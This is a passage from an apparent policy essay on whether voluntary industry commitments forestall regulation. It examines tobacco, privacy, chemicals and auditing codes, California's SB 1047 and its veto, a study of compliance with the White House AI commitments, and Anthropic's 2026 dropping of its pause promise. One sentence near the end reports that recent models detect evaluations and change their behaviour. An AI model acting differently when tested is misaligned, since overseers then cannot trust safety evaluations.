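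The threat of regulation became serious in January 1964, when the Surgeon General's advisory committee reported that smoking was a health hazard. The FTC held hearings that spring and concluded that cigarette advertising was deceptive (National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, *History of Tobacco Regulation*). Under pressure from the agency, nine companies set up a Cigarette Advertising Code and hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run it (Time, *Tobacco*, 1964). The code barred positive health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21, and Meyner could fine violators up to $100,000. The companies announced the code within a month of the hearings, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, which describes the announcement as a signal to Congress that the industry was ready to regulate itself and that the FTC was hindering it.

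In June 1964 the FTC issued a rule requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements. A year later Congress replaced it with a statute that required a warning only on packs, saying that cigarettes "may be hazardous" to health. Some of the alternatives were stronger, according to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*. The statute also stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969, so it was weaker than the rule that would have applied if Congress had done nothing. The advertising code gave the industry's allies a respectable reason to vote for the statute, although the tobacco states had plenty of votes and influence without it.

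As the restriction on the FTC neared its end, the federal broadcasting regulator proposed banning cigarette advertising from the air. Congress banned it from radio and television starting in January 1971. The companies got concessions in return. The Senate Commerce Committee's bill would have kept the FTC from acting on newspaper and magazine advertisements until the middle of 1972 and barred state and local regulation, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. Senators later shortened the FTC's wait. No federal agency received broad powers over how companies make and sell cigarettes until 2009.

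Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996) concluded in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* that companies had regularly broken the code's main provisions in letter and spirit. The industry quietly dismantled the enforcement machinery, including Meyner's powers, soon after adopting the code, and left enforcement out of the 1990 revision. Throughout those years, companies cited the code to fend off local, state and federal oversight of their marketing.

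Tobacco is also unusual because so many of the companies' internal papers have become public. Some concern Lebanon, where the health ministry was considering an advertising ban in 2000. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan that proposed voluntary concessions on marketing that would "put the matter to bed" for many years. This is direct evidence that the plan was meant to forestall a law. It doesn't prove that the American code of 1964 had the same purpose, but it shows that people in the industry understood how a voluntary code could be useful.

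### Online privacy

In 1998 the FTC surveyed about 1,400 commercial websites and found that most collected personal information, but only 14 per cent told visitors anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one within months. The FTC preferred to give self-regulation more time for adults. In 1999 it found that good practice was still far from widespread, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Privacy Protection*, but it again decided to wait.

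The agency judged websites by four principles: notice (telling people what the site collects), choice (letting them decide how it may use the information), access (letting them see what it holds about them) and security (keeping the information safe). In the 2000 survey, 20 per cent of a random sample of busy sites followed all four. Among the 100 most popular sites, the figure was 42 per cent, CBS News reported.

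The FTC then changed its mind. *Privacy Online* (2000), its report to Congress, recommended a law requiring commercial websites that collect personal information from consumers to follow all four principles. The commissioners voted three to two to issue the report. Commissioner Orson Swindle's *Dissenting Statement* called it an unwarranted reversal. Far more sites mentioned privacy than two years earlier, so anyone who expected the trend to continue could reasonably ask for patience. The majority, also reasonably, focused on compliance, which was still low after two years of encouragement.

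Thomas Leary, who agreed with only part of the report, said in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that the mere mention of privacy on a website might lead people to think they were well protected, and that many inconsistent promises could confuse them further. More voluntary policies could therefore leave consumers worse informed. This is the case in the economic models where citizens overrate a promise and give up a law they would have wanted.

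Congress passed no general privacy law. A new FTC chairman dropped the agency's request for one in 2001 and promised to enforce existing law more vigorously. California passed the first comprehensive state law in 2018 and other states followed, but there was still no federal equivalent by 2025. The voluntary policies account for only part of this delay. They held off legislation for two years, when interest in Congress was high, until a government survey found them inadequate and the FTC said so publicly.

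### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed all American chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Some people argue that the companies wanted to prevent "an avalanche of regulation", as Nick Basta put it in a trade magazine. But Congress had already required factories in 1986 to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and it tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990.

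The 1986 law made it possible to check whether Responsible Care worked, and the resulting evidence is the best from any of the six cases. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by the end. Members had to follow six codes that covered more than 100 practices but prescribed no results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

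King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Without this adjustment, a well-run plant could score worse than a badly run one just because it was larger or made dirtier products.

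King and Lenox found that companies that were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also cut their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to the sector norm. This difference in emissions cuts became statistically insignificant when they compared each company only with itself over time. However, that test could easily miss a real effect, because it could detect one only in the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

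The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. A trade association could truthfully have quoted that figure to a congressional committee, but it would have misled the committee about Responsible Care, because non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside attention at the companies that had not joined. However, their measure covers only toxic emissions, and members may have done better in areas such as emergency planning, or reported their emissions more fully.

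The association responded to the criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. So a voluntary programme can become stricter in response to criticism, at least when a statute has given the critics the data.

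### Auditing

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an independent accounting firm audit their accounts. After a run of corporate scandals, a Senate subcommittee's staff proposed in 1976 that the government set auditing standards. The accountants' professional body responded in 1977 with peer review. Every three years, one accounting firm would examine another's quality controls, and a Public Oversight Board, paid for by the profession, would oversee the process. A 1978 House bill to create a regulator did not pass.

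Peer review lasted about 25 years. The reviewers were competitors who could expect others to review them in turn, and they mostly checked whether a firm had good procedures. They didn't reopen audits that were the subject of lawsuits, which were the ones most likely to have gone wrong. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. At about the same time, Deloitte & Touche completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

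The telecommunications company WorldCom, another of Andersen's clients, admitted a huge accounting fraud the following June. Within weeks, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with only three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, sets standards for their audits and can fine them. The board was similar to the idea Congress had dropped in the 1970s. Peer review was not the only reason for the delay, since accountants also had effective lobbyists and investors were content while share prices rose.

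### The six outcomes

| Case | Threat of law | Who enforced the promise | Later law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Bills in Congress, 1977 | NIH, by withholding grants | No federal statute on the laboratory work | Law avoided, problem largely handled |
| Video games | Senate bill, 1994 | ESRB, with the large retailers | No federal law; California's struck down in 2011 | Law avoided, problem largely handled |
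| Cigarettes | FTC rule, 1964 | Code administrator, for a short time | Weak labelling law in 1965, broadcast ban from 1971, federal regulator in 2009 | Law weakened and delayed |
| Online privacy | FTC surveys and recommendation, 1998–2000 | The websites themselves | Children's law in 1998; general laws only in states, from 2018 | Law delayed |
| Chemicals | Public anger after Bhopal | Trade association, without penalties | New federal rules in 1990, soon after the programme began | Law not avoided; programme tightened after it failed to improve members |
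| Auditing | Congressional proposals, 1976–78 | Competing firms | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Self-regulation replaced after a failure |

### What separates the cases

The strength of the original threat only partly explains how well an industry regulated itself. Tobacco companies and accountants both faced serious proposals for regulation, but the threat faded once they had made their promises, and both regulated themselves badly. Video game makers remained under threat because states kept passing laws against them and the FTC kept scrutinising them. King, in the Tuck article, lists the threat of government regulation and pressure from campaign groups among the things that discipline members of effective programmes.

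Outside monitoring also helps, but only if somebody acts on the results. The FTC carefully monitored both video game sales and websites' handling of personal information. Game retailers could fix their problem by asking teenagers for identification, and national chains with reputations to protect mostly did. Websites had a reason to resist because the personal information they collected was often worth money to them. In auditing, hardly anyone outside the industry monitored individual firms, and Congress learned how poor the checks had been only after investors had lost their savings.

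Penalties have little effect if the people who can impose them are reluctant to do so. Meyner could fine a tobacco company $100,000 and the chemical association could expel a member, but both answered to the companies they were supposed to discipline. The NIH and Wal-Mart could each withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, and neither depended on the offender. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law makes the problem worse because it often stops competitors from punishing one another. The senators who wrote the video game bill recognized this difficulty and offered an antitrust exemption, but it excluded boycotts.

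The cost of keeping the promise probably matters at least as much. A video game company paid $500 to have a game rated and could keep selling it. A tobacco company that truly stopped appealing to young people would have lost its future customers. Self-regulation worked best in industries where it cost little, and a law would have cost those industries little too.

A visible disaster seems to determine when Congress acts. Congress passed a law regulating accountants within months of the Enron and WorldCom scandals, after 25 years of complaints had failed to produce one. Privacy had no comparable scandal around 2000, and the evidence in the FTC's survey was not enough to get a law passed. If this is right, the absence of a law may only mean that no such disaster has happened yet.

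### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these cases because they ended dramatically or because somebody wanted them remembered. In 1981, Watson and his colleague John Tooze published a 600-page collection of documents on the recombinant DNA dispute. They claimed it was as impartial as possible, but according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, it clearly reflected their own views. Scientists who had been right about the risk had a strong incentive to tell the story as a success for self-regulation, as did lawyers suing tobacco companies to find the companies' most damaging documents.

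Less dramatic cases of self-regulation get less attention. American alcohol companies have a code that bars advertising where more than 28.4 per cent of the audience is under age. No independent body monitors or enforces it, and companies often disregard it, according to *Harmful Marketing*. No scandal has ended the arrangement, and few people outside public health have heard of it. There may be many more codes like it, and many modest ones that work well enough that nobody complains.

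The choice of industries is also biased. Jennifer Nash, writing about environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments thought untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Because these industries already differed from ordinary ones, comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the codes. The most successful cases of forestalling regulation are also the least likely to be on any list, because if a company's promise keeps legislators from ever drafting a bill, there is no hearing or vote for a historian to find.

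Six cases chosen in this way can't show how likely AI developers' commitments are to hold, or how likely a law is to do better. The conduct in these cases was also easier to check. A 14-year-old secret shopper can test whether a shop will sell him a game, and factories have to report their emissions in pounds, but there is no similarly simple way to check whether a company has correctly judged that its model is too weak to help a terrorist.

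The closest comparison for a rare and catastrophic danger is probably nuclear power, which is outside the six industries. American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But there were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute with its power to close plants. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and their 2023 and 2024 commitments gave no regulator comparable power.

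## The argument that law is unnecessary: California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law requiring much of what AI developers had promised to do voluntarily. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. The state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and both houses passed an amended version at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then the White House commitments were a little over a year old and the Seoul commitments four months old, so developers who thought their promises made a law unnecessary could argue that during the debate over the bill.

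### What the bill would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined narrowly. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably severe, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

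Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's precautions, its tests for critical harms, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and how it would change the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, give the state attorney general the full one on request, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out as written.

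Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would have to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Other provisions would protect whistleblowers, create a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and require data centre operators to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

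The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not require such harm or threat for an injunction, so the state could have asked a court to order a developer to do something, or stop doing it, before any harm occurred.

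### How the protocols compared with companies' own frameworks

The resemblance to companies' safety frameworks was deliberate. In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener had published an outline of the legislation, SB 294, which would require developers to "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. "Responsible scaling" was then the usual term for what companies now call safety frameworks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the final bill mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

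That is a fair description of the protocol, but the surrounding rules were quite different from anything in a voluntary framework.

| | Voluntary frameworks and commitments | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Developer chooses them | Developer chooses them, but must take reasonable care |
| Acceptable risk | Developer decides | No unreasonable risk of critical harm; a court could disagree with the developer |
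| Halting | Seoul signatories promise to stop if they cannot keep a risk below their own threshold | No release while the risk is unreasonable |
| Changes | Developer may change its approach | Developer may change its protocol, but not the legal standard of care |
| Outside checks | Developer decides whether to have any | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Breach | No penalty | Lawsuit by the attorney general |

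The bill would also have given companies' practices some legal weight. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. The comparison would have counted against a company with an unusually careless protocol. If every company's protocol was weak, however, it would have helped them all, which is presumably why legislators made it relevant but not conclusive.

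### What the sufficiency argument has to establish

To use the sufficiency argument against a bill like this, an opponent has to defend three claims:

- developers have committed to the measures in the bill
- they keep these commitments and will go on keeping them
- a statute would therefore add cost but little safety

The claim about commitments was partly true in 2024. The largest developers had promised the White House that they would test their models, protect unreleased weights and publish reports. In Seoul, they had also promised to halt development if they couldn't control a severe risk. But they had not promised annual independent audits, a deadline for reporting incidents to the state, or the ability to shut a model down. Voluntary commitments also bind only the companies that make them, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to any developer above the threshold that did business in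 California, including companies founded later.

When legislators voted in August 2024, it was largely unknown whether developers would keep their promises. The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Garrison Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, wrote in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (August 2024) that compliance with earlier commitments had been imperfect.

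The claim about cost is hard to reconcile with the other two. If developers already test their models, most of the added cost would come from the risk of being sued. But that risk might also stop a company from skipping a test to meet a launch date. Opponents therefore can't easily argue both that the liability would be crushing and that it would do nothing for safety. They could more consistently argue that liability would make companies take the wrong precautions, such as withholding useful models, and many opponents of SB 1047 did argue this.

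### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce came nearest to making the sufficiency argument, and neither made all of it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024, a week before the final votes, and sent Newsom a copy. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, mentioned that the White House had secured voluntary commitments from leading developers, including OpenAI. Further on, he wrote that these commitments had "reinforced our existing practices" and had helped to standardise safety work across the industry. (He also described them as part of President Biden's executive order on AI. In fact the companies made them in July 2023 and Biden issued the order in October, as Kwon's own earlier paragraph implied.)

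Kwon didn't conclude that OpenAI was already behaving well and that a law would add little, though a reader could easily infer this. He never claimed that OpenAI already did what SB 1047 required, and he didn't mention the Preparedness Framework, which would have been his best evidence for that claim.

Kwon cited the commitments, along with the executive order, several international declarations and three bills in Congress, to show that the federal government was acting, and concluded that it should regulate frontier models. The commitments appear in two of the letter's nineteen paragraphs. In most of the others, he argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks, that states would compete with them for scarce specialists, that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that companies and engineers might leave California.

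Kwon presented the three federal bills as examples of efforts to regulate frontier models. By his own description, however, one would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and the other two would have widened access to research resources and expanded AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model. If California had followed his advice, the voluntary commitments and the executive order would have been the main protection until Congress passed something stronger. The letter is therefore an example of using voluntary commitments to forestall binding regulation, but only a marginal one, because Kwon offered the commitments as one part of a federal programme and said he wanted federal regulation to follow.

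The executive order was a better argument against the need for a law than the commitments were, because part of it was compulsory. Developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security had to notify the government when training them and share the results of safety tests. But a president can revoke an executive order, and the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal this one. The Markup reported in August that Wiener gave this as a reason for California to act. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

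### The Chamber of Commerce coalition

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote against the bill several times on behalf of business and technology associations. In March 2024 CalChamber and its allies told a state Senate committee that SB 1047 would burden developers "without commensurate gains in safety". They argued that California's rules would conflict with the federal standards then in preparation. They did not claim that developers were already doing what the bill required, although the quoted words alone sound like the sufficiency argument. They complained that the bill went further than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law to date. If that was right, the voluntary commitments could not have made the bill redundant.

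The commitments were more helpful in CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, a short appeal to legislators before they voted that summer. The coalition argued for a national approach to avoid fragmented regulation, and said this was why "many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. This explanation is odd, since the White House announced the commitments seven months before Wiener introduced his bill.

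The sentence about commitments is a small part of the alert. Most of the rest concerns liability for what other people do with a model, the effect on open models (whose weights anyone can download), the shutdown requirement, the duty to identify data centre customers, and vague definitions. The coalition also objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, which would burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

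On 6 September fourteen organisations asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In their letter, CalChamber again mentioned the White House commitments, which many of its members had supported along with executive orders by Biden and Newsom. The coalition said it would support "something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. Critics would recognise this as the behaviour they complain about, because the coalition cited milder measures it had already accepted while asking the governor to reject a stricter one. But it left room for a statute and did not claim in the letter that existing commitments were enough. As Lovely pointed out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that was one of the fourteen.

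### Google, Meta and other opponents

The passages The Markup quoted from Google's and Meta's letters do not mention the voluntary commitments. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, argued that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open models such as Meta's Llama.

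It would have been awkward for Meta to cite the White House commitments as a reason SB 1047 was unnecessary, because the bill required considerably more than the company had promised. The commitments covered the protection of unreleased weights, so Meta, whose strategy was to release its weights, could publish Llama without breaking its promise. SB 1047 would have required it to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from a model that strangers could modify and that Meta could never recall.

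Other opponents, unlike the developers that had made commitments to the White House, had no promises of their own to cite. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, was among the most vocal. It told Wiener in August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders complained of vague language and criminal penalties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a letter to Newsom, warned of harm to open models and a patchwork of regulations.

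The argument that voluntary commitments made the law unnecessary played a minor part in the public campaign against SB 1047. Opponents relied much more on arguments about liability, open models and federal responsibility. Critics who say the campaign tried to hide behind voluntary commitments mistake a few sentences in the opponents' letters for the whole case. Opponents may have argued differently in private meetings. OpenAI, for one, had discussed the bill with Wiener's staff for months before it sent its letter.

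### Wiener's reply

Wiener, the bill's author, talked about voluntary commitments more than anyone else. In a long letter answering Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July 2024, he pointed out four times that the large developers had already agreed to test their models for safety. He wanted a statute because voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". He also said in legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in a year or in five.

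Senator Scott Wiener made this argument again on the day OpenAI's letter arrived. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the bill asked large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing". He also said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and took this to mean that the company found the core requirements reasonable. He was nearly right about the letter, in which Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but not to any particular test or safeguard. It doesn't follow that OpenAI accepted the requirements, because a company that thinks a state shouldn't regulate something has little reason to go through the details.

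Senator Scott Wiener made the bill sound more modest than it was. When it passed the Senate for the last time, by 29 votes to 9, he said it "codifies commitments" that the largest AI companies had already made (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office). This was true of the testing, which he considered the heart of the bill, but not of the annual audits or the 72-hour deadline, so CalChamber was right to say that the bill went beyond the commitments. Both sides had an incentive to exaggerate, because Wiener wanted to reassure moderate legislators and his opponents wanted to alarm them.

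His use of the commitments suggests that they can help legislators as well as lobbyists. A company that has publicly promised to test its models can hardly claim that testing is impossible, and a senator can ask why it objects to a law that requires testing. This is the opposite of what critics fear, but it helps only with measures that companies have already promised.

### Why a promise and a liability differ

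Opponents replied to Wiener that the bill would make companies legally promise that their models were safe, with the attorney general ready to sue, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. They expected this to discourage companies from sharing their models' underlying code. A developer could intend to test every model and still not want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether it had tested well enough.

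To illustrate the objection, CalChamber compared the bill to a law that would make the manufacturer of any engine above a certain horsepower guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with it, and hold the manufacturer automatically liable if somebody did. This overstates the bill, which required reasonable care, a much lower standard than a guarantee. It also excluded harms that the developer's own model did not cause or materially enable. But the comparison has some force, because the bill did require developers to consider how other people might modify their models, and nobody had much experience of what reasonable care meant in that situation.

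Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for damages under ordinary tort law, whatever the model had cost to train. SB 1047 gave the right to sue over violations mainly to the attorney general. In July Wiener described that right as very narrow, arising only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The version that passed in August was somewhat broader because it also let the attorney general seek fines for an imminent threat to public safety.

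If Wiener was right that the bill added little liability, it would have cost developers little but given them less additional reason for caution. It would have changed developers' behaviour more, for better or worse, if opponents were right that the new liability was large. The main disagreement about the bill was therefore over how much liability it added, and the voluntary commitments could not settle that because they carried none.

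### The veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention voluntary commitments or companies' safety frameworks. His main objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and that legislators had not based it on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

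Newsom rejected much of what the sufficiency argument depends on. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe and enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not, rejecting OpenAI's central argument.

Newsom's reasons were closer to other parts of the opponents' case. CalChamber had argued for months that a model's size was a poor measure of danger and that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Newsom may have taken these points from the coalition or reached them independently, since many academics and members of Congress had also criticised the bill. He also cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and risk analyses by his own agencies. The institute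 could not make its guidance binding, so he was relying to some extent on voluntary measures, though these were government recommendations rather than companies' promises.

Neither objection is entirely convincing as a reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, Newsom could have signed a law on large ones and asked for another to cover the rest. The bill also provided for annual updates to the computing threshold from 2027, which partly answers his worry that it could not adapt. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's stated reasons may not have been his real ones, and he had said in public that he wanted California to keep its lead in AI.

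Even so, Newsom's omission of the voluntary commitments is significant, because OpenAI and CalChamber had both raised them in letters he received, one as a copy and the other addressed to him. Opponents of SB 1047 did prevent a law, and a few of them cited the commitments, but nothing in the public record shows that this made a difference. The simpler explanation is that Newsom found the other objections more persuasive or more useful.

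The veto nevertheless left voluntary commitments in place of the statute. Senator Scott Wiener said that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", and that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later and Newsom signed. Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the bill would make the largest developers disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.

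## Whether voluntary commitments deliver what a law would

The argument that voluntary commitments are enough assumes that developers keep them. Since the fight over SB 1047, researchers have checked what companies published against the 2023 White House commitments. Events in 2026 also showed what developers do when keeping a promise goes against their interests.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

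In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' wording. For instance, they scored the promise to protect model weights on whether the company stores weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

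Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 judgments, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got the point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

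The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple did worst, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies were weakest on the security of model weights, where most of the sixteen scored zero. The average for this category is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results, because Palantir, a data analytics company, has a score of zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second.

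The average includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which a frontier AI law would probably not cover. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, are therefore a better test of the argument that voluntary commitments are sufficient.

| Company | All commitments | Red-teaming | Security of model weights | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
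| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% |

These six averaged 74 per cent and the other ten 41 per cent. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House list, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Wiener had regarded testing as the central part of SB 1047. A legislator who accepted that large developers already tested their models properly would have had public evidence for only two of them.

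Some of the points were also easy to get. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Companies that generated no images or sound still got full marks on labelling such content. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations.

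The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies disclose, rather than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero. Scores can also be too high, because a company could get a point for a helpful step while doing something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the child protection point for partnering with two child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

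Roughly a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders couldn't confirm that companies had kept about half of their promises, but this doesn't show that the companies broke them. A statute such as SB 1047, which would have given the attorney general access to full safety protocols, could help with verification even if every company was keeping its word.

A statute would do less to improve the quality of the tests. Rost points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, which would undermine a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one. No equivalent scores exist for AI companies under a binding law, and Wang and colleagues themselves say there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better.

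### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also withdraw a promise. From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the new version, Anthropic promised to publish its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

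Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also complained that governments had been slow to act, and said that one company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The point about competitors is serious, since a company that pauses alone bears all the losses and may prevent nothing. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It had hoped that other developers would follow, and many did publish frameworks, though some stated no conditions for halting development.

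Critics saw the revision, by a developer that had made safety central to its reputation, as proof that a voluntary promise lasts only until it becomes costly, as Wiener had warned in 2024. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The revision is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it couldn't control a severe risk. However, signatories could change their approach if they published their reasons, as Anthropic did.

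Whether a statute would have made a difference depends on its terms. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a developer replace its framework as long as it publishes the new one and explains the change. SB 1047 would have been stricter. It would have banned unreasonably risky releases regardless of what competitors were doing, and Anthropic could not have avoided the ban by rewriting its protocol. Anthropic could probably still have trained a model that was too risky to release, so even SB 1047 would not have covered everything it had promised.

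A statute would also have bound Anthropic's rivals, or at least those doing business in California. Anthropic dropped the promise largely because others might not stop, and a law that stopped them would have removed much of that reason, although a Chinese developer with no American business could still have continued. The company's best defence of the revision is that a developer can't be expected to keep such a promise alone, which is a problem for the sufficiency argument.

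### Incidents and pauses in 2026

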